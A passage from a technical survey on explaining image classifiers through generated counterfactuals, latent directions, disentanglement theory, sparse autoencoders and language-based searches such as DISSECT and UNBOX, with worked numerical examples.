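Recent methods try to combine the image quality of diffusion models with attributes that people can tell apart. *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) groups the latent codes of images within a class and finds a direction for each group, because the images can differ greatly and a single direction may represent only one kind. The paper reports that this method produces several distinct counterfactuals better than earlier methods do.

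Bender and Morik (2026) object in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* that earlier gradient-free methods, including Sobieski and Biecek's, have no explicit way to keep edits few and different from one another. Their method, DiDAE, splits an image's embedding (the list of numbers that a large pretrained model such as CLIP uses to represent the image) into separate directions. If labelled attributes are available, DiDAE rotates the directions to match them. Otherwise it uses the directions along which the embeddings vary most, which may not correspond to anything a person would name. A diffusion decoder then shows what each direction changes.

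To explain a particular classifier, they first distil it into a linear surrogate, whose score for an embedding $z$ is $w \cdot z$. The sign of the score determines the class. For each direction $v_k$, they change the embedding by

$$\delta = -\frac{2\,(w\cdot z)}{w\cdot v_k}\,v_k.$$

The new score is $w\cdot z - 2(w\cdot z) = -w\cdot z$, so the surrogate's answer reverses exactly. If $v_k$ has length 1 and the score is 3, the step is 12 units long when $w\cdot v_k = 0.5$. When $w\cdot v_k = 0.05$, it is 120 units long, which may take the embedding far outside the range of real images. Any direction with even a slight effect on the surrogate can reverse the answer if the step is long enough, so the length of the step matters as much as the reversal.

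Because the formula applies to the surrogate, its edits may not change the original classifier's answer. Bender and Morik tested DiDAE on a network that classified the brightness of a small square. In 98% of the training images, the brightness of the background revealed the correct answer. They counted a reversal as valid only if a second network, trained to imitate the first, also changed its answer. This excludes edits that work only because of quirks in one network's weights. DiDAE produced valid reversals for 17.5% of its images, compared with 36.0% for SCE, a method that uses gradients. DiDAE produced about 64 images a second, while SCE took about 50 seconds per image.

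Bender and Morik also used the generated images to retrain the network so that it relied less on the background. They averaged accuracy over all combinations of class and background, and measured how much of the gap between the network's original accuracy and 100% the retraining closed. DiDAE closed 82.6% of the gap with labelled directions and 75.7% without labels, compared with 88.8% for SCE. The test favoured DiDAE in one respect, because the embeddings it used came from a model trained to predict the four quantities that determined each image, including background brightness.

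## Learning several distinct ways to change the decision

Several independent attributes of an image may lead a classifier to the same answer. It might classify a skin lesion as melanoma because of a ragged border, an uneven colour or ink marks a surgeon drew beside it. StylEx looks for such attributes after training its generator. Another group of methods trains a generator to redraw an image so that the classifier gives it a chosen probability. The first of these methods learned only one way to change the image, and a later one learns several at once.

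### Redrawing an image at a chosen probability

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, start with a classifier $f$ that returns the probability of a class, such as "smiling". An encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$, and a generator $G$ redraws it:

$$x_\delta = G\big(E(x),\, c_f(x,\delta)\big).$$

$\delta$ is the change in probability that the user requests. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into equal bins, and $c_f(x,\delta)$ is the index of the bin that contains $f(x)+\delta$. With ten bins, a user can take a face with a 15% probability of smiling and request 25%, 35% and so on up to 95%. The resulting images form a traversal in which the smile gradually grows.

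Training imposes three requirements:

- The images must look real, which a discriminator checks.
- The classifier's output must match the request. The loss includes the divergence between the requested probability and the probability that the classifier gives the new image, so training needs the classifier's gradients.
- The rest of the image must stay the same. One loss compares the original with the image drawn for $\delta = 0$. A cycle loss compares the original with the result of changing the probability and then changing it back.

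Singla and colleagues applied the method to a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. As the requested probability rose, the hearts in the generated images grew, although training used no information about heart size. The generator did not reliably preserve fine details such as the shape of the collarbones.

They also trained a smile classifier on biased data in which every smiling face was male. When they requested a lower probability of smiling, 35% of the generated faces changed apparent gender, compared with 8% for an unbiased classifier. When they requested a higher probability, the figures were 12% and 7%. Crowd workers rarely noticed the bias. When asked to choose whether the biased classifier's traversals changed "smile" or "smile and gender", they chose the second answer only 12.5% of the time. The smile and gender changed in the same series of images, and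 the gender change was subtle.

### One route across the decision boundary

The generator receives only an image and a bin number, so it draws just one image for each requested probability. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this on a classifier known to accept a picture if the object is red or the floor is cyan. Given a blue object on a green floor, the generator can satisfy a request for a high probability by changing either colour. Once it has learned to change one, no term in the loss rewards it for showing the other. In the test, progressive exaggeration found only one of the two colours.

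Ghandeharioun and colleagues built a baseline whose generator takes a second input, a concept number $k$ from 0 to $K-1$, meant to select a different change for each value. Both concepts changed the same colour, because the losses were just as low when the generator ignored $k$.

### The second network

DISSECT keeps the concept number and adds a network $R$, the disentangler, which takes the images before and after a change and predicts which concept the generator used. The concept number is chosen during training, so it serves as the correct label and no human labeling is needed.

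The generator now takes an image, a requested probability $\alpha$ and a concept $k$. Let $\bar{x} = G(x, c(\alpha,k))$ be the new image, where $c(\alpha,k)$ encodes $\alpha$ and $k$, and let $\tilde{x} = G(\bar{x}, c(f(x),k))$ be the image produced by using the same concept to return to the original probability $f(x)$. Training combines five losses.

The classifier loss makes the output follow the request:

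$$L_f = -\alpha \log f(\bar{x}) - (1-\alpha)\log\big(1 - f(\bar{x})\big).$$

For a request of 0.8, this loss is 0.50 if the classifier outputs 0.8 and 1.03 if it outputs 0.3. The paper prints the formula without the minus signs, and training on that version would push the output towards 0 or 1 whatever the request. A footnote confirms that the intended loss is the usual one.

The reconstruction loss applies when the request equals the probability that the image already has. Every concept should then leave the image alone:

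$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big\lVert x - G(x, c(f(x),k)) \big\rVert_1.$$

The cycle loss, $L_{\text{cyc}}$, is the average of $\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert_1$ over concepts and requested probabilities. It penalizes changes that cannot be reversed, which makes the generator less likely to replace a face with a different, smiling one.

The adversarial loss, $L_{\text{GAN}}$, trains the discriminator to score real images above 1 and generated images below −1, and trains the generator to produce images that score higher.

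The disentangler's loss is

$$L_r = \mathrm{CE}\big(e_k, R(x,\bar{x})\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(e_k, R(\bar{x},\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $e_k$ is the correct concept and the cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that $R$ assigns to it. The first term covers the change and the second covers its reversal, so $R$ has to recognise a concept in both directions.

Suppose there are two concepts and both turn the floor cyan. The two sets of images look the same, so $R$ can do no better than assign each concept a probability of 0.5. Each term is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and $L_r$ is 1.39. If one concept recolours the object instead, $R$ can assign the correct concept a probability of 0.99, and $L_r$ falls to 0.02. Training both the generator and $R$ to reduce this loss favours concepts that are easy to tell apart and that each look similar from image to image. A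 person can then describe each concept once for the classifier as a whole, whereas Singla and colleagues had presented their method as a local explanation.

But $R$ receives only the images, not the classifier's output. Two concepts could both turn the floor cyan and differ only in an irrelevant tint, and $R$ would still distinguish them. The classifier loss wouldn't prevent this either, because both concepts would change the classifier's decision as required.

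### Five measures

Ghandeharioun and colleagues evaluate explanations by five properties:

- Importance is how closely the classifier's output follows the requested probability, measured by their correlation among other statistics.
- Realism is how closely the generated images resemble real ones, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better) and by a new classifier that tries to separate the two kinds.
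- Distinctness is how well another new classifier can tell from the original and altered images which concept changed.
- Substitutability is how well a classifier trained only on generated images performs on real ones.
- Stability is how little the explanation changes when the original image receives a small amount of random noise.

Distinctness measures almost exactly what $L_r$ trains, but with a new classifier. It shows that the training worked and that the result does not depend on one particular $R$, but it would also not detect the problem of the irrelevant tint.

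A high distinctness score is of little use if importance is low. On the coloured shapes, one modified variational autoencoder also reached 100% distinctness, but none of its images changed the classifier's decision to positive.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes, and the rule about red objects and cyan floors. When the goal was to make the classifier accept a picture, DISSECT's two concepts changed the two colours separately. Making it reject a picture with both a red object and a cyan floor is harder, because both colours have to change. In that task, DISSECT's concepts changed both colours together and differed only in the new colours they introduced.

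For the second experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues created SynthDerm, a dataset of more than 2,600 images of artificial skin lesions. A lesion counts as melanoma if it is asymmetrical, has a jagged border, has uneven colour or does not fit in a 40-by-40-pixel square. Surgical markings are not part of this rule, but they appear more often on the melanomas, so a classifier can learn to use them. When set to find five concepts, DISSECT found colour, diameter, asymmetry, border, and a combination of surgical markings and colour.

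The third experiment used a deliberately biased smile classifier, trained on a sample of CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Every smiling face in the sample had blond hair or a fringe, and every other face had dark hair and no fringe. One of DISSECT's two concepts mainly turned the hair blond, and the other added a fringe without changing the hair colour.

The table compares DISSECT with the baseline that has a concept number but no disentangler. Recall is the share of changes to a concept that the new classifier identified correctly. The stability column gives the mean squared difference between images, so lower is better.

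| Dataset | Method | Distinctness, accuracy | Distinctness, recall | Importance (correlation) | FID | Substitutability, accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Baseline | 45.3% | 30.3% | 0.9 | – | 91.0% | 0.128 |
| 3D Shapes | DISSECT | 100% | 100% | 0.8 | – | 100% | 0.102 |
| SynthDerm | Baseline | 85.1% | 0.7% | 0.81 | 24.3 | 74.3% | 0.239 |
| SynthDerm | DISSECT | 96.0% | 74.6% | 0.92 | 27.5 | 81.0% | 0.338 |
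| CelebA | Baseline | 18.7% | 15.2% | 0.86 | 13.3 | 91.8% | 0.446 |
| CelebA | DISSECT | 95.0% | 96.1% | 0.84 | 11.1 | 91.9% | 0.567 |

The disentangler made the concepts much more distinct on all three datasets. On the lesions, recall was 74.6% with it and 0.7% without it. The accuracies, 96.0% and 85.1%, understate this difference, since a third method also scored 85.1% without identifying a single concept (its recall was zero). Even with the disentangler, the new classifier missed about a quarter of DISSECT's changes, so the five concepts were not fully separate.

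The improvement had small drawbacks. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe DISSECT as best in all categories on the lesions, but the baseline had a better FID and was more stable. The FID matters less, because it relies on a network trained on ordinary photographs and because the classifier used to separate real from generated lesions did no better than chance for either method. DISSECT was also less stable on the faces, where a little noise in the original photograph changed the generated one more than it did with the baseline.

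The fifth concept changed both surgical markings and colour, and had a correlation of 0.92 between the requested and actual probabilities. Because uneven colour is a genuine sign of melanoma in this dataset, the correlation doesn't show how much of the effect came from the markings. Adding only markings to a benign lesion would measure their effect directly.

### How strongly to separate the concepts

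The weight $\lambda_r$ on the disentangler's loss sets how much separation counts relative to the other requirements. Ghandeharioun and colleagues set it to 10 for the shapes and 2 for the other datasets, and varied it on CelebA. The last column shows the accuracy of the classifier that distinguishes real from generated images, where 50% is ideal.

| $\lambda_r$ | Distinctness, accuracy | Importance (correlation) | Real or generated, accuracy |
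|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.7% | 0.86 | 49.3% |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 0.87 | 49.6% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 49.2% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 0.04 | 98.3% |
| 100 | 96.3% | 0.21 | 99.7% |

At a weight of 10, distinctness was as high as ever, but the concepts had almost no control over the classifier and the images were obviously artificial. The generator had satisfied $R$ with changes that were easy to tell apart but did not explain the classifier. A weight of 10 had worked on the shapes, so a weight that works on one dataset can fail on another. Users therefore have to check importance and realism at the weight they choose. The original weights came from looking at sample images and training curves.

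Poor image quality alone did less harm. With a smaller generator, the new classifier correctly identified 99% of the images as real or generated, yet importance was 0.82 and distinctness was almost 100%. But with an even smaller generator, importance fell to zero.

### Planted flaws and real classifiers

In all three experiments, Ghandeharioun and colleagues knew in advance what the classifier should have learned. They could therefore check the answers, which is rarely possible with a real classifier. The planted features were also few and clearly visible, which made the task easier. The flaw in the lesion data is realistic, though. *OASIS Generating Synthetic Skin Artifacts* (2026) cites earlier research in which surgical markings on real photographs increased false diagnoses of melanoma.

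Ghandeharioun and colleagues also fixed the number of concepts beforehand, at two for the shapes, five for the lesions and two for the faces. For the shapes and the faces, this matched the number of planted features. With a real classifier, nobody knows the right number. Too few concepts would force the method to omit reasons or merge them. If there are too many, $L_r$ still requires every concept to look different, which may lead the generator to produce spurious differences. They suggest ranking the concepts by importance so that users can ignore weak ones, but did not test whether this helps.

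They also ran no user study, and identified the concepts as "blond hair" or "jagged border" through their own inspection. They state that DISSECT is not guaranteed to find all of a classifier's biases, and that some concepts may not mean anything to a person. *TensorFlow Implementation of DISSECT* provides the code and settings for repeating the three experiments.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five dermatology classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. It used an improved form of progressive exaggeration, with one way to change the decision for each image, and left people to separate the attributes. For each photograph, the generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists independently listed the differences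 without knowing which version was which, and the researchers combined their notes on thousands of images.

The dermatologists most often noted darker pigmentation, which doctors also associate with melanoma. They also found that some classifiers responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. This approach needs no fixed number of concepts and gives them medical names from the start. But it takes a lot of expert time and can miss hard-to-see changes that have a large effect on the classifier.

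DeGrave and colleagues found that the original form of progressive exaggeration could alter attributes irrelevant to the classifier, and they changed the training to prevent this. DISSECT builds on the original form, so it may have the same weakness.

Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery*, return to automatic separation, but as a later step. They worked with a classifier for eight kinds of skin lesion, trained on real photographs:

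1. A diffusion model, guided by the classifier's gradients, gradually changes each photograph towards each of the seven other classes. From 23,868 photographs, this produced about 1.86 million images.
2. A variational autoencoder trains on all these images. They differ mainly in ways that affect the classifier, so its latent numbers should describe those differences.
3. A search based on AttFind changes one latent number at a time and keeps those that most increase the probability of a class.

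One of the latent numbers that raised the probability of melanoma darkened the corners of the picture, an artefact of the instrument doctors use to photograph lesions. Nobody had planted this flaw, so finding it is better evidence of practical use than finding the markings in SynthDerm. The method was less successful at separating concepts. Many of the latent numbers for melanoma had much the same effect, darkening the lesion and brightening the skin around it, and several of those for ordinary moles made the whole image redder. DISSECT's disentangler penalises this kind of repetition. Varshney and colleagues compared their images with those of an earlier diffusion method, DiME, but not with DISSECT, so it is unclear which approach separates concepts better on real lesions.

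Some recent methods start from named concepts instead of having to discover them. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build a classifier into the generator, and users switch its concepts on or off before the generator redraws the image. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes each image with its own list of concepts in plain language and uses them to explain why a classifier labels a photograph private or public. It measures how much the explanations of one image differ and checks for "explanation collapse", where different images receive nearly the same explanations. DISSECT's distinctness score has no such check, and even improves when the changes are similar across images. That suits a global explanation, but it could hide reasons that apply to only a few images.

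Researchers have begun to test related methods with experts. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025), eye specialists could hardly distinguish the generated retinal images from real ones. This is stronger evidence of realism than an FID, but it does not show that people can recognise several separate reasons for a classifier's answer. The crowd workers who overlooked the change in gender did so even though the faces were realistic.

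## Whether a latent direction describes the model or the generator

A latent direction explains a classifier through images produced by another network, the generator. It may therefore reflect how the generator arranges its images rather than how the classifier makes decisions. Part of this problem exists even without a classifier, because unlabelled images do not determine which directions a generator should have.

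### Rotating the axes of a Gaussian

Suppose a generator draws grey discs from two latent numbers, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for brightness. Each number comes independently from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Since $u^2 + v^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the probability density keeps its form:

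$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2}.$$

So $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second generator could take $u$ and $v$, convert them back into $z_1$ and $z_2$, and draw the disc. It would produce every image exactly as often as the original generator, but its directions would mix the two factors.

| One step along | Change in size | Change in brightness |
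|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | +1 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 0 | +1 |
| $u$ | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| $v$ | +0.71 | −0.71 |

Nobody who sees only the discs can tell which generator drew them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this. For any two or more independent factors $z$, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, yet almost everywhere each new coordinate depends on every old one. The theorem also covers distributions that a simple rotation would visibly change, such as a uniform distribution over a square. A method that separates the factors in $z$ must mix those in $f(z)$, and the images give no reason to prefer one set of factors over the other.

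*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many images, so more data would not help. Disentanglement without labels therefore needs an inductive bias, an assumption built into the method that makes it prefer some solutions to others. The assumption must also be true of the data. Real images may have enough structure for this to work, and the theorem does not rule that out.

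### A comparison of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods have suitable biases. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, each with a different penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each kind on seven datasets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (the starting points for training), for a total of 12,600 combinations. The true factors of these datasets are known, so the researchers could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

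On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with poor settings and a favorable seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unfavorable seed.

Without labels, a user can't tell which run happened to disentangle well. Reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another. The table shows how often a model with those settings did at least as well as a randomly selected one.

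| Measure used to compare the models | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Another measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Someone explaining a classifier for real photographs usually has no labels for the underlying factors, so the right-hand column is closer to their situation. In that column, the choice was only slightly better than random.

Stronger penalties did reduce the correlations they directly target, which are those between latent numbers sampled from the encoder. But researchers usually represent an image by the encoder's average output, and for most methods the correlations between those averages increased. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), covers more than 14,000 models and adds that the measures differ systematically in what they score as disentangled.

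### What the classifier's answers add

Methods that explain classifiers use information from the classifier as well as unlabelled images. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe their method as disentanglement supervised by the classifier's probabilities, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues treat the probabilities and gradients as weak supervision, which is information short of full labels.

This information can settle the disc example. Suppose a classifier answers "large" for every disc above average size. By O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' measure, size then has an influence of 0.69 nats on the answer, while $u$ and $v$ have 0.19 each. Training with one causal factor would produce size as that factor, although the images alone could not distinguish size from $u$.

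The classifier's answers don't determine how to divide up the variation it ignores. If the discs also varied in position, a latent direction could still mix position with brightness. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' proof for a linear classifier allows this mixing because it fixes only the causal direction, and the other directions can rotate among themselves. This does little harm to an explanation, which can leave those directions out.

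Mixing among the relevant factors matters more. Suppose the classifier accepts only discs that are both larger and brighter than average. The table gives the influence in nats.

| Two causal factors | Both together | First factor alone | Second factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and brightness | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Both pairs have the same joint influence, as with O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' "and" classifier, so training does not favor size and brightness, the two properties this classifier tests. A user might instead see a strong factor that makes discs larger and brighter and a weak one that makes them larger and darker.

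O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also consider averaging the influence of each factor alone. In this example the average is 0.22 for size and brightness and 0.19 for $u$ and $v$, so this measure would favour the classifier's own conditions. They chose the joint measure because it favours factors that affect the answer in combination, though they accept that separate measures might make the latent space easier to visualise. Neither measure could help if the classifier responded only to a disc's distance from the average in both factors combined, because it would have no preferred axes and every rotation would be equally good.

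DISSECT's second network, which predicts which concept changed an image, does not settle whether a latent direction describes the model or the generator. The network can succeed even when each direction mixes several properties, because "larger and brighter" is as easy to distinguish from "larger and darker" as size is from brightness.

### When weak supervision fixes the axes

Pairs of related images can help identify factors that single images leave undetermined. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs that share some factors and differ in the rest, such as two frames of a video. Nobody has to label the factors or say which ones changed.

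If two discs differ only in size, they differ in one coordinate when described by $z_1$ and $z_2$, but in both when described by $u$ and $v$. Requiring a model to represent such pairs by changing a single coordinate therefore rules out the rotated axes. Under the theorem's assumptions, every model that reproduces the distribution of pairs is disentangled. It recovers the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, so "size" might be recovered as either radius or area.

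The pairs must follow the assumed process, and different pairs must share different factors. If size and brightness changed together in every pair, the pairs could not be used to separate them. Unrelated photographs do not meet these conditions, but an auditor could create suitable pairs by photographing the same face with and without glasses.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses when three kinds of supervision are sufficient for disentanglement. Restricted labelling gives the values of only some factors. Match-pairing supplies pairs of images known to agree on a factor, and rank-pairing indicates which of two images has more of it. The experiments confirmed the guarantees and limits that the theory predicts.

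All these results recover the factors that produced the data. The classifier may combine those factors in its own way, so researchers still have to measure its response to each one. But with the axes fixed, two researchers would at least be measuring responses to the same factors.

### Three ways a direction can mislead

Even a well-defined direction can misrepresent the classifier, for instance when the generator cannot produce the feature the classifier uses. The standard StyleGAN2 generated only healthy retinas and so changed none of the disease classifier's predictions. In such cases, failing to find a direction for a feature is not evidence that the classifier ignores it. A useful check is to encode and reconstruct real images and see whether the classifier's predictions stay the same. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues include this comparison in their clothing experiment, which separates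 the accuracy lost in reconstruction from the accuracy lost by changing a factor.

Attributes that occur together in the data can also change together along one latent direction. In the artificial melanomas of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, one of DISSECT's concepts changed both uneven colour and surgical markings. Moving further along that direction would still change both, so separating their effects may require an image editor or a staged photograph.

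The output may also change because of details that people overlook. Crowd workers, for example, missed the change in apparent gender in the biased smile classifier's traversals. One could test for this by copying only the change people noticed into the original photograph. If the classifier's output changes much less than it did along the traversal, something else in the image contributed.

### Whether the generator follows the dataset

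Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) argue in *GLANCE* that most methods for explaining a classifier with generated images train the generator from scratch, which makes the explanations more faithful to the dataset than to the classifier. Their generator instead starts from the classifier's internal features.

The charge is plausible for a generator that never receives information from the classifier, since it would be trained the same way for any classifier. Kori and colleagues did not test the charge directly. They mainly compare their method with LIME, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and GradCAM, which score the importance of features or regions and do not train image generators.

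A method that trains its generator from scratch can also include the classifier. The methods in *Explaining in Style* and DISSECT both use the classifier's output to train the generator, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that this "supports fidelity by design". The retinal result is evidence for this in the case of features that a generator would otherwise omit.

This answers only part of the criticism. Any change that has the right effect on the classifier's output meets the training requirement, so the generator may still change two attributes that occur together in the dataset, or a detail nobody notices. Using the classifier's internal features also rules out models available only through a web service. Kori and colleagues found that some of StyleGAN2's learned features were strongly correlated, and added labelled attributes and a further penalty to separate them.

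### Directions inside the model

Sparse autoencoders avoid the image generator altogether. They take directions from the model's own activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces, so they need internal access. Let $a$ be the list of activations for one input. An encoder turns it into a much longer list of features $f$, most of which are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

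where $b$ is a constant and each $d_i$ is a direction in the layer. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. People then interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. These can be real images or texts, so a poor generator cannot hide anything.

The choice of directions is still not unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed between training runs. With 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between seeds, though some older versions of the method were more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

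In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in vision models, where training a sparse autoencoder on slightly different data could produce sharply different sets of directions. They improved stability by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. As with surrogate trees, a repeatable result can still be wrong. A feature may also be active without affecting the answer, so researchers have to change it and check whether the output changes.

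### Describing a classifier in words

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, replace the search through latent space with a search through language. Their method needs only a classifier's output probabilities. For each class, it looks for words whose pictures receive a high probability:

1. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a prompt, starting with "a picture of a random object".
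2. The classifier returns the probability $s_t$ of the chosen class.
3. The method compares $s_t$ with a running average of earlier scores to determine whether the prompt is improving. It also calculates how far $s_t$ is below a threshold.
4. A table converts these two results into a short instruction, such as to continue with small adjustments or to try a different subject.
5. One language-model agent suggests changes to the prompt, and another rewrites it in at most 20 words.

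Whenever a prompt scores above the threshold, the method splits it into words, generates an image from each meaningful word alone and scores that too. The five highest-scoring words become the description of the class. Keeping a record of these words is useful because a class can have several triggers. A "dog sled" class, for example, might respond to huskies, snow or a sled, while the latest prompt may contain only one of them. The agents also receive the last ten prompts and suggestions, which helps them avoid repeating failed changes.

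The main experiments used a probability threshold of only 0.01, so a prompt could contribute words even when the classifier gave the class a low probability, although the final ranking favours words with higher scores.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested 30 ImageNet classes on two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The other methods in the table need the model's weights, and WWW and CLIP-Dissect also need a set of images. Each cell gives the result for ResNet50, then for ViT-B/16.

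| Method | Match with class names | Match with captions of training images | Match with validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

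The paper calls the scores similarities, but they may be the share of classes matched correctly, since 0.03 is what guessing one class in 30 would give. UNBOX had the best results on the transformer in the two text comparisons, but was behind WWW on both classifiers in the image comparison. These are good results for a method with so little access.

They are weaker evidence that the words describe the classifier's reasons. A classifier that recognises snorkels by the surrounding water should have "water" in its description, which would lower the match with the class name. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some low scores reflect real bias in the classifier. But a low score could equally mean that the search failed. The paper lists a human validation among its contributions but gives no results from one.

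Pictures of water, waves and marine animals often triggered ResNet50's snorkel class. Typing scenes triggered the transformer's "space bar" class even when the key was not visible. Carnemolla and colleagues examined such pictures with GradCAM heatmaps, which need access to the model's internals, so a user of a web service could not repeat that part of the check.

Carnemolla and colleagues also used the method to look for known biases. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The search started from "a picture of a bird" and used another model to describe the high-scoring pictures. It found "water" for water birds and "branch" for land birds, without needing any training images. They then used these words to sort the training images into groups and retrained a classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%,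 compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. On CelebA the three figures were 90.0%, 47.7% and 90.0%.

The search is slow and depends on features that people can name. Each step took about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, so a class that used all 1,000 steps would take more than four hours. The method had trouble with the class "howler monkey", where the classifier seems to respond to subtle foliage textures that are hard to describe in a prompt.

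UNBOX also relies on a generator, a text-to-image model that can add objects the prompt doesn't mention. A prompt for "ocean" might produce a diver with a snorkel, and the classifier would then give "ocean" a high score because of the snorkel. Testing the classifier on real photographs of the sea with nobody in them would show whether water alone is enough for a high score.

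## The two approaches applied to the same classifier

Surrogates and latent directions are easiest to compare on a classifier whose rule is known. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained one on computer-drawn scenes from the 3D Shapes dataset to test DISSECT. The classifier accepts an image if the object is red or the floor is cyan.

### A decision tree and an additive surrogate

The scenes in *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) vary in six ways, with ten hues each for the floor, the wall and the object, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen orientations. The dataset contains each of the 480,000 combinations exactly once. If "red" and "cyan" mean one hue each, a tenth of the images have a red object, a tenth have a cyan floor, and the two colours are independent. The classifier therefore accepts $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%$ of the images.

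An auditor who has the labels for all six factors can grow a decision tree on the classifier's answers. At the root, testing for a red object and testing for a cyan floor each reduce the Gini impurity by 0.146, while testing wall colour, size, shape or orientation doesn't reduce it. The tree might test the object first, accept the image if the object is red, and otherwise test the floor. These two tests reproduce every answer. Their order is arbitrary, so it doesn't show that the first colour matters more. The tree also depends on how the labels describe colour. If hue is a number running around the colour wheel, cyan lies in the middle of the range, and isolating it takes two tests, one for each side.

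Without the labels, the auditor has only the 12,288 numbers that make up each image (64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each). Every test in a soft decision tree like Frosst and Hinton's would weight all of these numbers, and the auditor would have only these filters of weights to interpret. If one filter put most of its weight on the bottom of the picture, the auditor could guess that the floor matters. A filter for the object's colour would be harder to interpret because the object changes size, shape and angle.

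For an additive surrogate, let the classifier's output be 1 when it accepts an image and 0 when it rejects one. Let $r$ be 1 if the object is red and $c$ be 1 if the floor is cyan, and let both be 0 otherwise. The output is then $r + c - rc$. The best additive approximation is

$$\hat F = 0.01 + 0.9r + 0.9c.$$

The output is always 1 when the object is red. Otherwise it averages 0.1, because a tenth of the floors are cyan. Red therefore contributes the difference, 0.9, and the same argument applies to cyan. The constant of 0.01 makes the surrogate's average equal the classifier's, which is 0.19.

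| Object red | Floor cyan | Images | Classifier | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 388,800 | 0 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 43,200 | 1 | 0.91 |
| no | yes | 43,200 | 1 | 0.91 |
| yes | yes | 4,800 | 1 | 1.81 |

The surrogate's average squared error is 0.0081 and the variance of the classifier's output is $0.19 \times 0.81 = 0.1539$, so the surrogate explains 94.7% of the variance. Images with both colours make up 1% of the dataset but account for 81% of the squared error. For these images the surrogate adds 0.9 twice, once for each colour, although either colour alone is enough for the classifier to output 1.

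If the auditor counts any prediction above 0.5 as an acceptance, the surrogate agrees with the classifier on every image, so its fidelity is 100%. The choice of scale can also hide the error. Tan and colleagues distil a classifier's logits rather than its yes-or-no answers. If the classifier gave probabilities of 1% and 99%, an additive surrogate of the logits would assign a probability above 99.99% to images with both colours, which is less obviously wrong than a prediction of 1.81.

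The part of the output that the additive surrogate misses is $-(r-0.1)(c-0.1)$, and adding it as a pairwise term makes the surrogate exact.

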